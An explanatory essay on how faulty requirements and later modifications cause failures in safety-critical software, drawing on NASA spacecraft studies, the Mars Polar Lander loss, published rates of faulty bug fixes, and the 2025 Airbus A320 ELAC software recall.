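Spacecraft losses are better evidence about faulty requirements than medical device recalls, because developers write down each spacecraft requirement separately and investigators can compare each one with the code. Investigators can sometimes also identify the kind of specification error, which matters because tests catch some kinds much more easily than others.

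### Four kinds of specification error

Suppose a controller fills a water tank. It reads a level sensor, opens a valve when the tank is low and closes it when the tank is nearly full. Even if the programmer is careful, any of four errors could make the tank overflow.

The first kind of specification error is a missing requirement. Nobody wrote down what the controller should do if the sensor's cable comes loose. A disconnected sensor reads zero, the program treats zero as an empty tank, and the valve opens and stays open.

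Engineers can follow a wrong requirement exactly and still get a bad result. For example, a specification might require a tank's fill valve to close when the tank is 98% full, even though the pipe between the valve and the tank holds enough water to make the tank overflow.

An ambiguous requirement can produce different behavior depending on who reads it. Suppose a tank's inlet valve must close once the water level "has been above 90% for five seconds". The writer meant five seconds in total, but the programmer restarts the count every time the level dips. Incoming water makes waves that keep restarting the count, so it never reaches five and the valve stays open.

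The fourth error is a false assumption about the equipment or another component. For example, the specification writer chooses the closing level for a valve that shuts in two seconds, but the buyer orders one that takes 30 seconds. The spin dryer's 20-second lock was similarly based on the assumption that the motor drive would brake the drum.

NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because its navigators wrongly assumed that a contractor's data met the specification. The specification correctly required metric units, but according to the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, which reviewed NASA's Mars missions in early 2000, Lockheed Martin supplied the navigation data in English units. The navigators read the numbers as metric, and the spacecraft flew into the atmosphere.

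These types overlap. The loose cable could also count as a false assumption that cables stay connected.

### What testing against a specification can find

Testers usually work through the specification and write at least one test, with an expected result, for each requirement. A system can therefore pass every test even if the specification omits a requirement, such as what to do when a level sensor is disconnected. Measuring how much of the program the tests exercise doesn't reveal the omission, because the tests can run every existing line of code without showing that some code is missing. A tester might unplug the sensor anyway, but would then have to decide whether the result was acceptable without a requirement to check it against.

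The other three errors are easier to catch. A wrong requirement gets tested, and although the valve will pass by closing at 98%, someone may notice that water has spilled. Ambiguity can come to light if the tester and the programmer read a sentence differently, which is more likely if they are different people. A false assumption about the valve's speed will show up in tests with the real valve, but not in tests with a simulator built on the same assumption.

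### Errors found while testing Voyager and Galileo

*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Engineers caught these errors before they could do any harm, so Lutz judged them by their potential effects and counted an error as safety-related if those effects were significant or catastrophic. 87 Voyager errors and 122 Galileo errors met that standard, or 54% of the total.

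Lutz traced the errors from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the development process that made the mistake more likely. In 52% of Voyager's safety-related errors and 47% of Galileo's, the required function was present but behaved incorrectly. The rest were omitted operations, wrong values for limits or conditions, and interface faults (incorrect interactions with other components). The omitted operations were often checks that incoming data were reasonable, like the one the tank controller lacked.

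The main human mistake behind non-interface faults was failing to recognise or understand a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related errors involving this mistake, a requirement was missing. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, rather than within a team. Errors with no safety effect more often began in design.

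Lutz's study is good evidence that requirements and communication between teams produce dangerous faults, but it can't show what share of failures in flight they cause, because it counted errors caught in testing, before they could cause a failure in service. The mix of faults that testers catch can be very different from the mix they miss. Suppose a program has 50 faults from bad requirements and 50 from bad coding, and testing finds half of the first group and 90% of the second. Requirements then account for 25 of the 70 faults caught (36%) but 25 of the 30 that remain (83%). The errors in the study had also survived earlier tests of the separate parts, which probably removed many simple coding mistakes.

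### Prokop's 55 incidents

In the NASA study *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop classified 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in which unexpected software behavior caused deaths, lost missions, other serious losses or close calls. The incidents occurred in operation as well as testing. About 90% involved spacecraft, launch vehicles, aircraft or missiles, and the rest were well-known medical and commercial cases.

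In 47 of the 55 incidents (85%), the software produced wrong output, and in the other eight it stopped or lagged badly. One would expect this if bad requirements were common, because a program that follows a bad requirement keeps running normally. A watchdog timer, which detects when a computer stops responding, would not catch the error, and restarting the computer would only make it follow the same instructions again. Prokop judged that a restart would have fixed only one of the 47.

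The 85% figure probably overstates how often software fails this way in general. NASA's teams looked for documented incidents with serious consequences, and histories of spaceflight rarely record minor failures, such as a computer freezing for a second and restarting.

Prokop also judged that adding code could have averted 22 of the incidents (40%). Only 10 of the 55 incidents in the paper's table were conventional programming errors, such as a mistyped keyword or two processes interfering with each other's timing. That matches the 18% given in the results section, though the abstract gives 16%. None of the incidents came from the programming language, compiler, development tools or operating system.

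The 40% counts cases of missing code, which can occur even when the requirements are complete. Prokop cautions that the study describes how the software misbehaved, not why people programmed it that way. Code can be missing because nobody wrote a requirement for it or because a programmer overlooked a correct one. A wrong requirement usually produces code that is present but does the wrong thing. The share of specification errors among the 55 could therefore be higher or lower than 40%.

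Many of the ratings are also subjective. In a March 2024 presentation on the same 55 incidents, Prokop repeats the 85% and 40% figures but gives different answers from the paper on whether a restart would have fixed the 2003 North American blackout and the 2021 Facebook outage. Prokop also says that very few of the coding and logic errors were "mistakes".

Prokop's advice on backup programs depends less on the exact percentages. Like Bell, Prokop sees little protection in a backup that shares the main program's specification. The paper recommends giving the backup independent requirements and tests, which matters more than writing it in a different language. It cites an experiment by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) in which programmers wrote several versions of a program from one specification. Two or more versions failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have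 if their failures were independent.

### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

One of Prokop's 22 incidents with absent code is the loss of Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999. A review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory concluded in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the most probable cause was the software shutting down the descent engines 40 metres above the ground. The board found compelling evidence for this but could not confirm it with flight data, because the lander sent none during its descent. The board also could not rule out six other plausible causes.

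Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and accepted two "contact" readings in a row as a landing.

The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute, and the jolt could make a sensor briefly register contact. In tests, the average length of this false signal ranged from 5 to 33 milliseconds. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds can't produce two readings in a row, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always does. If the signal is equally likely to begin at any point between readings, the chance between those limits is (t − 10)/10, where t is the length in milliseconds, so a 16-millisecond signal has a 60% chance of being mistaken for a landing.

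After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, in a cold vacuum chamber. One leg produced a 26.5-millisecond signal in the first test and another produced a 25-millisecond signal in the second, so either test would have caused a false detection of landing.

The software falsely detected a landing at 1,500 metres and stored the result, and nothing in the program cleared it. The software could not shut down the engines until the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres.

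| Moment | Sensor reading | Stored landing indicator | Engine shutdown enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | No contact | False | No |
| Legs unfold at about 1,500 m | Contact, for a few milliseconds | Becomes true | No |
| The next minute or so | No contact | Still true | No |
| 40 m | No contact | Still true | Yes, so the engines stop |

At 40 metres, the software checked for broken sensors by rejecting any that were signalling contact, since the lander was still in the air. The false signal had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensor passed the check, and the software shut down the engines because of the stored indicator.

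The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second with 40 metres left to fall. Under Martian gravity of about 3.7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the ground at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.4. For the 2001 lander, engineers corrected the program by adding a line that reset the indicator to false before each check.

### How the requirement got lost

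The engineers had written a requirement that should have prevented this, which was that use of the sensor data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface". They later raised the altitude to 40 metres. The sentence before it in the system requirements called for sampling the sensors from before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor load constant, because sudden changes had caused trouble on earlier missions.

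Programmers worked from a second document, the software requirements specification. Engineers copied the touchdown requirements into it but left out the sentence about altitude. JPL thinks this omission may be why the programmers saw no need to clear the indicator at 40 metres. The code seems to have met the touchdown requirements they were given. It sampled the sensors at the right rate, checked for bad ones, and registered a landing after two contact readings from a good sensor.

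The lost sentence might not have been enough, because it was ambiguous. A programmer could reasonably have thought that storing a reading at 1,500 metres was not "using" it, as long as the engines kept running until 40 metres. The sentence also didn't mention the false signals it was supposed to guard against. Lengthening the two-reading check would have been a poor substitute, because the software would have needed five contact readings in a row to reject a 33-millisecond signal. The fifth could have come as late as 50 milliseconds after touchdown, using up all the time allowed for stopping the engines.

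The board's account of the tests shows how many chances the project had to find the fault:

- On 16 June 1997, a test of the legs revealed the false signal, but nobody recognised its importance.
- Two weeks later, a group reviewed the touchdown code line by line. The engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the signal, was not there.
- Programmers tested the code against the software requirements, which did not include the rule about altitude.
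- Another test simulated a sensor stuck permanently on "contact". The software correctly ignored it, which gave the engineers some confidence in the design, but nobody tried a signal that came and went.
- On 4 June 1998, engineers unfolded the legs with the flight software running. An error in a wiring drawing had led to the sensors being connected incorrectly, so the software could not detect their signals. Technicians fixed the wiring and pushed on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but did not unfold the legs again.

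A test of the 2001 lander revealed the fault when an engineer pressed the touchdown simulation button too early. He released it as soon as he realised his mistake, and was surprised when the engines shut down anyway.

This loss can be classified in several ways. JPL's board listed the missing software requirement as a contributor, while the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team called the underlying cause inadequate software design and systems testing. Prokop classified the error's location as sensor input. Under HSE's scheme, it could count as either a specification error or a design error.

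A second fault on the same spacecraft is easier to classify. The lander was required to switch to a backup radio receiver if it went too long without a command from Earth, a requirement much like those on other planetary missions. But after landing, the program first checked whether any new command had arrived, and skipped the timer if none had. If the receiver had failed during descent, no command could have arrived, so the timer would never have switched to the backup. A separate sequence of commands, due to start a few days after landing, would probably have made the switch.

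This was a design error. The specification was correct, so a tester with only the written requirement could have found the error by disabling the receiver before a simulated landing and waiting. The project missed it because its tests always included a command after landing.

### The hindsight objection

The doubt about hindsight in HSE's study also applies to Mars Polar Lander. Once a lander has been lost, it is easy to write the requirement "The software shall ignore contact signals while the legs are unfolding." If calling a specification inadequate means only that someone can write such a requirement after the failure, we learn very little from it.

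Prokop gives the example of F-22 fighters whose computers crashed when they crossed the international date line in 2007, on their first overseas deployment. The pilots lost navigation and communication. Prokop asks whether someone should have written a requirement about the date line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem.

A specification writer who lists the date line should presumably also list the poles, the equator, leap days and midnight on New Year's Eve, and it is unclear where the list should end. A general requirement to navigate anywhere on Earth would cover them all. If the F-22 had such a requirement, its failure came from design and testing; otherwise, the specification was incomplete. Investigators could therefore classify the same failure differently, depending on how much detail they think a specification should contain.

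I would give more weight to what people knew beforehand and whether they had a reason to act on it. The date line is well known, and the aircraft's route crossed it. The case against the Mars Polar Lander specification is even stronger, because engineers had already written the altitude rule and the leg test had shown the false signal more than two years before the landing. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) describes the signals as known. Lutz's 1993 paper had already repeated safety researcher Nancy Leveson's warning that designers often wrongly assume they can predict the conditions software will meet, with brief false signals as an example.

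Other cases seem to have been unforeseeable. Prokop classifies nine of the 55 incidents (16%) as "unknown-unknowns", which a project could not have discovered with reasonable effort. One example is the unexpected oscillation that destroyed a Delta III rocket in 1998. All nine are among the 22 incidents with absent code, so by Prokop's judgement, people could reasonably have foreseen the other 13, including the F-22 and Mars Polar Lander incidents.

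That judgement also comes from hindsight, and Prokop calls it highly subjective. One of the nine is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software responded to faulty sensor input in a way that led to crashes in 2018 and 2019. Even if nobody could have foreseen the first crash, it is hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the second. Lutz had also recommended in 1993 that requirements include checks on input data. A stricter judge might therefore count fewer than nine, although Prokop considers 16% conservative.

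Part of the objection still holds even when the relevant facts were available, because people also have to recognise which facts matter. JPL's board rated the pre-launch checks of 14 of the lander's functions, including touchdown sensing, as inadequate. If the lander had crashed because fuel shifted in its tanks, investigators could have pointed to an inadequate check there too. The touchdown-sensing flaw was also hard to see in the code. In Dr. Dobb's *Error Checking*, an engineer who already knew which routine was faulty reported that he needed a long session with pencil and paper to confirm the board's explanation.

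So it is fair to call the lander's specification inadequate, but not to conclude that any competent team would have noticed. It would be useful to judge the 15 incidents behind HSE's 44% in the same way, but that requires knowing what the people involved knew at the time, which the percentages don't show. Engineers may be unable to specify some requirements before a system enters service. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, observe that engineers on complicated systems such as spacecraft continue to discover requirements during and after deployment.

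## How modifications introduce new faults

When engineers discover a requirement after a system enters service, they have to modify the system to meet it. The modification can work as intended and still add a fault, often in a part of the system they had no reason to check.

### From a change request to an overflowing tank

Suppose the controller that fills a water tank reads the level once a second. While the valve is open, the water rises by 0.4% of the tank's height every second. The valve is slow, so water keeps coming in at that rate for 20 seconds after the controller sends the close command, which adds 8%. The original engineer therefore programmed the controller to send the command at 90%, and the water stops at 98%.

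Five years later, the operators file a change request because waves keep setting off the low-level alarm. A programmer replaces each reading with the average of the last 30, which smooths out the waves. The false alarms stop, but the average lags behind the actual level as the tank fills, so the tank overflows the next time it is filled.

When the level is rising steadily, an average of the last 30 readings is 14.5 seconds out of date. The water rises 5.8% in that time, so the average reaches 90% when the true level is 95.8%. Another 8% then flows in, which brings the level to 103.8%.

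The trouble began when people forgot why the program used the number 90. The program doesn't include the calculation behind it, so a newcomer can't see that it leaves only 2% to spare. Yin, Yuan and colleagues found in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011) that 27% of the incorrect fixes they studied came from developers who had never worked on the affected files.

The programmer then misjudged which parts the change would affect. Finding everything that a proposed modification could affect is called change impact analysis. The request was about the alarm, so the programmer checked the alarm but not the valve routine, which used the same stored reading. A search for the reading's name would have found both uses in a small program, but in a large one the reading might pass through a file or a second computer under another name, and the search would miss it.

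The change also broke the valve routine's assumption that the reading was up to date. Nobody had written this assumption down because it had always been true. The routine became wrong without anyone editing it, and a reviewer comparing the two versions line by line would have seen only the new averaging code, which was correct.

Next, the tester checked only the part that had changed, by making waves in a half-full tank and confirming that the alarm stayed silent. Filling the tank to the top, as the commissioning team presumably did, would have revealed the overflow. When a change breaks something that worked before, engineers call it a regression, and repeating old tests to look for one is regression testing. These tests take time and most of them pass, so people are tempted to skip them. They also can't reveal the loss of something that nobody had tested before.

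A change can also undo an earlier correction. Suppose someone had dealt with the loose sensor cable by making the program close the valve whenever the reading was exactly zero. The next programmer could lose this correction by starting from an older copy of the program, much as programmers revised the wrong master copy in some of the recalls Wallace and Kuhn studied. Or the correction could remain in the program but stop working properly. After the cable comes loose, the average takes 30 seconds to fall to zero, and on the way it passes through values low enough to open the valve.

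Several modifications can also combine to cause a failure, as they did at the radiation shield door.

Installing new equipment can cause a failure even when the equipment itself is harmless. *Digital Systems Software Requirements Guidelines*, a 2001 collection of 45 failures prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a case from January 1998. Staff at a Southern California Edison nuclear plant switched to a backup security computer so they could fit a chart recorder to the primary one. When they restarted the primary, its network server function did not start. The main security program could not detect this and tried to take back control, causing a conflict that brought down the backup too. Staff had posted guards beforehand and restored both computers within about ten minutes.

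The collection attributes this failure to requirements that did not cover unusual start-ups. That seems right, but the compilers chose failures because better requirements would have prevented or softened them, so the collection can't show how common such cases are.

### How often corrections are faulty

Corrections are easier to study than other modifications, because a faulty one tends to lead to a second correction of the same code.

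Hatton's figure of one in seven for faulty corrections comes from Ed Adams's 1984 study of IBM software. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), an article for working programmers, quotes a lower estimate from the software consultant Capers Jones (not the Jones who described HSE's study). He estimated that roughly 7% of repairs add a new defect, rising to more than 20% in very complex and poorly structured programs.

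Yin and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes, depending on the system, were incorrect and affected users. The rate was 39% for concurrency bugs, in which activities running at the same time interfere with each other. These bugs often appear only under certain timing, so a programmer may test a fix many times without learning whether it works.

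The figures from operating systems are minimums, because researchers can count only the incorrect fixes that somebody noticed. Some incorrect fixes may leave part of the old fault in place without adding a new one, so the share of fixes that introduced new faults is probably lower than the share that were incorrect. Operating systems are also unusually intricate, and a short program in a plant interlock may be easier to correct safely.

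None of these figures covers fixes written by AI, and there is no good reason to assume the rate would be the same for them. An AI system may know more about programming in general than the average programmer but less about why a particular valve closes at 90%.

### The cost of faulty corrections

Suppose a program has N faults, and each fix removes one fault but adds p new ones on average. After F fixes, the expected number of faults left is:

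N − F + pF = N − F(1 − p)

If a system starts with N faults and each fix introduces an average of p new ones, removing them all takes an average of N/(1 − p) fixes. With 100 faults and p = 0.2, the first 100 fixes add 20 new faults, fixing those adds four more, fixing the four adds 0.8, and so on. The team therefore needs 100 + 20 + 4 + 0.8 + … = 125 fixes on average.

The table applies the formula to the published rates, with p set to the share of incorrect fixes. This is right if each incorrect fix leaves exactly one fault behind, either the old one or a new one.

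| Source of the rate | Kind of fix | p | Fixes needed for 100 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capers Jones | Typical repairs | 0.07 | 108 |
| Adams, cited by Hatton | IBM software | 0.14 | 117 |
| Yin and colleagues, lowest | Operating systems | 0.148 | 117 |
| Capers Jones | Poorly structured programs | 0.20 | 125 |
| Yin and colleagues, highest | Operating systems | 0.244 | 132 |
| Yin and colleagues | Concurrency bugs | 0.39 | 164 |

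At these rates, faulty fixes add work but don't stop a team from making progress. The number of fixes needed rises steeply as p approaches 1. At p = 0.5, 100 faults take 200 fixes; at 0.9 they take 1,000, and at 0.99 they take 10,000. If p is 1 or more, fixes add at least as many faults as they remove on average, so the team would do better to rewrite that part of the program or leave it alone.

The formula assumes that p stays constant, the team eventually finds every fault, including the new ones, and nobody adds features in the meantime. It gives the average number of fixes. If each fix adds either one fault or none, independently of the others, the standard deviation is √(Np)/(1 − p). That is about 5.6 in the 125-fix example, so a team might need 115 or 135 fixes.

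The assumption that the team finds every fault is the least realistic. Users may find the new faults instead of the team. The formula also counts a fault that crashes a machine every week the same as one nobody will ever encounter.

### Adams's case against installing every fix

Adams studied preventive service, in which customers install fixes for known faults before those faults cause trouble. Installing a fix takes work, and the fix may contain a fault of its own. Adams argued that the benefit of a fix depends on how many problems the original fault would have caused. Around 2% of the faults in his data caused most of the failures, so most fixes had very little benefit.

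Suppose a program has 100 known faults. Two of them each cause one failure a year on a customer's machine, and the other 98 each cause one every 1,000 years. One fix in seven adds a new fault, and new faults are similar to the original ones, so a new fault causes 0.021 failures a year on average. Installing a fix therefore adds an average of about 0.021/7, or 0.003, failures a year. That is far less than the one failure a year prevented by fixing either of the two frequent faults, but three times the 0.001 failures a year prevented by fixing one of the other 98.

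A customer who installs no fixes can expect about 2.1 failures a year. Installing all 100 fixes reduces this to 0.30, but installing only the two important ones reduces it to 0.10.

The customer needs to know which two faults are important. The supplier can often tell, because a fault that causes frequent failures will already have affected other customers, while one found by reading the code may never have affected anyone. Under these assumptions, it makes sense to install fixes for problems that many users have reported and wait on the rest.

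The argument is weaker for security faults. A condition that would arise by chance once in 1,000 years can arise tomorrow if an attacker creates it. The argument also treats all failures as equal, though a customer might reasonably accept several extra screen freezes to prevent one release of toxic gas. The number of machines matters too, because one failure per 1,000 years of running is negligible for a single machine but means six failures a year in a fleet of 6,000 running continuously.

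### Lehman's laws

Meir Lehman, who studied how large programs changed over successive releases, argued that a team can rarely correct the important faults and then stop modifying a program, because users' needs change. In the preface to *Program Evolution* (Lehman, 1985), he describes the common contrary belief that a program, once free of bugs, should be able to serve its purpose forever.

Lehman (1980) proposed several laws of software evolution. Under the law of continuing change, a program in real use must keep changing or become steadily less useful. Under the law of increasing complexity, a program becomes more complex and its structure deteriorates as people change it, unless they do extra work to prevent this.

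The first law applies to programs that are part of some human activity, so a routine that calculates square roots can stay the same indefinitely. A control system has to keep changing, partly because installing it changes the activity. For example, once a tank fills automatically, the operators stop watching it, so they need an alarm they didn't need before.

Together, the laws suggest that N never reaches zero and that p rises as a program ages. If new features add 100 faults a year, the team has to make about 108 fixes a year at p = 0.07 and 125 at p = 0.2. Capers Jones's higher figure for badly structured programs is consistent with a rising p, although he compared different programs rather than following one as it deteriorated.

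Later data support the first law fairly well. Between April 2005 and December 2014, for example, developers made 8,770 changes to Linux's system calls, the functions through which programs request services from the operating system. But researchers tend to study heavily used programs, and rarely study systems like a controller that has run unchanged in a pumping station for 20 years.

The evidence for the second law is harder to interpret. In a sample of 2,060 bugs from Linux, Mozilla and Apache, mistakes in what the program was meant to do became more common as the software evolved, while mistakes in handling memory became less common. Growing complexity could explain the first trend, but so could better tools that removed memory errors and left the others as a larger share. The findings can also depend on how researchers measure complexity, because a program can grow more complex as a whole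 while its average routine gets simpler.

The words "unless they do extra work" make the second law difficult to refute, because a rise in a program's complexity fits the law and any fall can be explained by extra work. I would treat it as a warning about neglected maintenance, not a prediction that every old program will get worse.

### The Airbus A320 update of 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air, on its way from Cancún to Newark, when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces records from America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the loss of altitude as about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. (Some early press coverage said that nobody was hurt.)

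BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a preliminary notice from the French accident investigators, says that the nose-down movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The notice adds that it probably happened during a switchover between elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the aircraft's pitch and roll by moving the elevators and ailerons. The airline's defect report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, identified ELAC 2 as the cause, and technicians replaced it.

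On 28 November 2025, Airbus told operators that it had found a vulnerability to solar flares in the ELAC B computer when it ran software version L104. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive the same day, *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025), which classed L104 as affected and the earlier L103+ as serviceable. Airlines had to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. The regulators warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed what the aircraft's structure could withstand.

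The return to L103+ was a rollback to the version before the faulty update. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the American version of the order, covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need the work. It estimated three hours of labour per aircraft, costing $255, but had no figure for parts and did not count cancelled flights.

#### How an update could make radiation more dangerous

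Computer memory stores numbers as bits, each 0 or 1. A high-energy particle can flip a bit, which engineers call a single event upset. For example, flipping the second digit of 00000010, which represents 2, gives 01000010, or 66. The change could matter a great deal if the number is an elevator command.

An update can change how many of the bit flips caused by particles do harm, though it doesn't change how many particles hit the computer. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual protections. Several computers can perform the same calculation and outvote one that gets a different answer. Programmers can also store important numbers more than once. The landing-gear software for the Airbus A380, which Daniels helped write, kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could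 detect the error and restore the value from another.

In a hypothetical program, 200 critical bits have no such protection, but each is in use only 1% of the time, so on average two are vulnerable at any moment. An update adds one unprotected 32-bit number that stays in memory for the whole flight. This raises the average to 34 vulnerable bits, making the program 17 times as susceptible on the same hardware and in the same radiation. Ordinary ground tests would be unlikely to reveal this, because the new function would work correctly until a particle struck a vulnerable bit.

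Daniels suspects that L104 similarly introduced a function that the other computers did not cross-check and that had too little protection in the software. He says this is a guess, and Airbus has not published the fault in the code.

#### What investigators have established

EASA says that its emergency directive addressed "a susceptibility introduced by a software update" and that the issue "manifested itself" on the JetBlue flight. The directives call a malfunction of the affected ELAC only a "possible contributing factor" on that flight. The NTSB uses nearly the same words for the design of the ELAC software and says the investigation is ongoing.

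Both statements can be true if L104's susceptibility is more certain than its role in this incident. Engineers can compare two versions of a program in a laboratory, but it is much harder to prove that a particle flipped a certain bit over the Gulf of Mexico. According to *Single Event Upset*, by the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, Airbus tested several scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out all of them except radiation. This is useful evidence, but it establishes radiation as the cause only if Airbus considered every plausible alternative.

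The Sun probably wasn't responsible. Airbus spoke of "intense solar radiation", but SIDC found that no solar proton event was in progress at the time and considers a cosmic ray more likely. A strong solar storm arrived on 11 November, but that was 12 days after the incident.

Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus have a different explanation. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports their allegation, so far unproven, that JetBlue already knew of a fleet-wide autopilot problem during ELAC switchovers. Their lawyers point out that the French notice mentions a switchover and not radiation. However, that notice was based on the first information from the United States. Both explanations could also be true, since corrupted data could conceivably cause a switchover.

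The update may have changed more than software. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, noted that the emergency directive required airlines to "replace or modify" the computer, which would be odd wording for a simple software reinstallation. He suggested that L104 hardware might be more sensitive to radiation, or that its software might contain new conditional actions that corrupted data could trigger.

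The superseding directive offers a simpler explanation for the wording. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued on 8 July and effective from 22 July, lists two kinds of L104 computer, only one of which can accept new software through a data connection. Technicians could reload that kind but would have to replace or otherwise modify the other. TRT World's *Airbus races to restore fleet after record recall over software flaw* had also reported that some older aircraft would need new computers.

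If L104 did contribute to the upset, it is an unusually clear example of a fault introduced by a modification, because the aircraft dated from 2005 and the software was recent. The change may have been a safety improvement. According to the title of a FlightGlobal article, which Ladkin linked to with a warning about possible errors, the update was designed to protect against loss of control in flight. If so, the rollback removed that protection along with the susceptibility.

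Daniels assumes that Airbus intends to develop another version that restores the new function safely. The 2026 directive still prohibits L104 on the affected aircraft, but airlines no longer have to use L103+ and can install any later ELAC that Airbus's instructions allow.

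## How unchanged software fails when its circumstances change

Leaving a program unchanged avoids the faults that editing introduces, but the program can still fail because it relies on assumptions that can stop being true. These include assumptions about the equipment, how people use the program, and the size of the numbers it will handle.

The original tank controller, without the averaging, had little margin for such changes. It sent the close command at 90%, and the water that came in afterwards raised the level to 98%. The table shows what would happen if the same program ran in different circumstances.

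| What changes | Effect | Final level |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4% per second for 20 seconds | 98% |
| The valve stiffens with age | Water comes in for 26 seconds | 100.4%, an overflow |
| Operators add a second pump | The level rises by 0.6% per second | 102%, an overflow |
| The plant copies the controller to a smaller tank | The level rises by 0.8% per second | 106%, an overflow |

HSE's scheme would probably put the stiff valve under maintenance, the second pump under changes, and the smaller tank under specification or design, even though the program does the same thing in all three cases.

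A program can also reach a limit by running for long enough. Suppose the controller has a backup rule that closes the valve after ten minutes, in case the level sensor fails. It measures the ten minutes with a running count of tenths of a second, stored as a 32-bit number that can't exceed 2,147,483,647. The count reaches that maximum after 6.8 years. If it then stays there, every later fill seems to take no time, so the backup rule never closes the valve, and probably nobody notices until the level sensor fails too.

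Dates have similar limits. Many older programs store the date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in a 32-bit number that reaches its maximum on 19 January 2038. Control equipment installed in 2026 could easily still be in use then. A new location can also expose a limit. The F-22s' software had worked until the aircraft reached the international date line, where their computers crashed. Growth in workload can have the same effect. Prokop's list of 55 incidents includes an Amazon cloud service that went down in 2020 when it reached its maximum number of threads, the separate tasks that a computer runs at once.

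### Seven spacecraft after launch

*Operational anomalies as a cause of safety-critical requirements evolution* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2002) examined what went wrong on seven spacecraft in flight, including Galileo, Cassini, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander. Operators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory file a report whenever a spacecraft does something they did not expect, even if nothing is broken. The study covered the 189 most critical reports. Of these, 145 led to changes in procedures, documents, ground software and the like. The other 44 concerned flight software, which runs on board the spacecraft.

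| Response | Reports |
|---|---|
| Correction to the code only | 15 |
| New requirement | 11 |
| Correction to the design logic | 9 |
| Correction to a faulty earlier patch | 2 |
| Use of an existing emergency command | 1 |
| Correction not made, because of cost and schedule | 1 |
| Unclassified | 5 |

Seven of the 11 new requirements dealt with rare events. Three of those events caused an overflow, in which data outgrew the space set aside for it. In one case, both units of a redundant pair failed, the queue of messages overflowed and the computer restarted. Another time, debris temporarily kept a spacecraft from working out its position.

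The other four requirements compensated for hardware problems. A damaged solar panel could not deploy as planned, a spacecraft rotated unexpectedly when a thruster fired, and noise near an antenna disturbed some sensors. In the fourth case, the software had switched off a failed component. Engineers realised that its two backups might later fail in a worse way, so they gave the software a way to turn the least damaged of the three back on.

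In these cases engineers changed the software to deal with a hardware problem, because they could send a new program into deep space but not a spare part. They made a larger change of the same kind after November 1999, when Deep Space 1 lost its star tracker, the sensor it used to determine its orientation. They reprogrammed the on-board camera to do the job. Counting failures by what engineers changed would therefore attribute some hardware failures to software.

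Faulty patches account for two of the 44 reports, or 5%, compared with the 79% that the FDA attributed to changes. However, Lutz and Mikulski did not record when each fault entered the software. Operators send a spacecraft new programs before each phase of its mission, so some of the 24 corrections to code and design may have been to software written after launch.

There is also some direct evidence that updates caused more trouble than the two patches suggest. In *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski classified 199 critical reports from the same seven spacecraft and found that 29% involved system testing, which they attribute to the many updates spacecraft need. Twenty of the reports came from missing files, wrong versions and similar mix-ups during that testing.

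### Missing requirements and incorrect ones

Lutz and Mikulski were surprised to find that the original requirements had rarely been incorrect. All 11 changes to the requirements added something new. At first sight, this conflicts with Bell and HSE's view that most serious failures begin in the specification.

Much of the conflict comes from the definition of a specification error. HSE counts a missing requirement as one, and missing safeguards were probably the most common kind in its study. By that definition, the seven requirements for rare events are specification errors, and the four for hardware arguably are too. Lutz and Mikulski would probably not object, since they wrote in 2004 that missing or erroneous requirements often cause accidents in systems already in service.

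The share also depends on which reports and which problems are counted. The 11 new requirements are 25% of the 44 flight-software reports but 6% of all 189. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, used a wider definition and found 25 reports involving requirements, or 13% of the 189. They added seven cases in which operators met a new requirement with a procedure, and seven in which the software had behaved as required but someone had misunderstood what it was supposed to do. One added case was a need to recover commands that had not yet run when the software stopped abnormally. The 2002 paper describes what seems to be the same case as not involving flight-software requirements.

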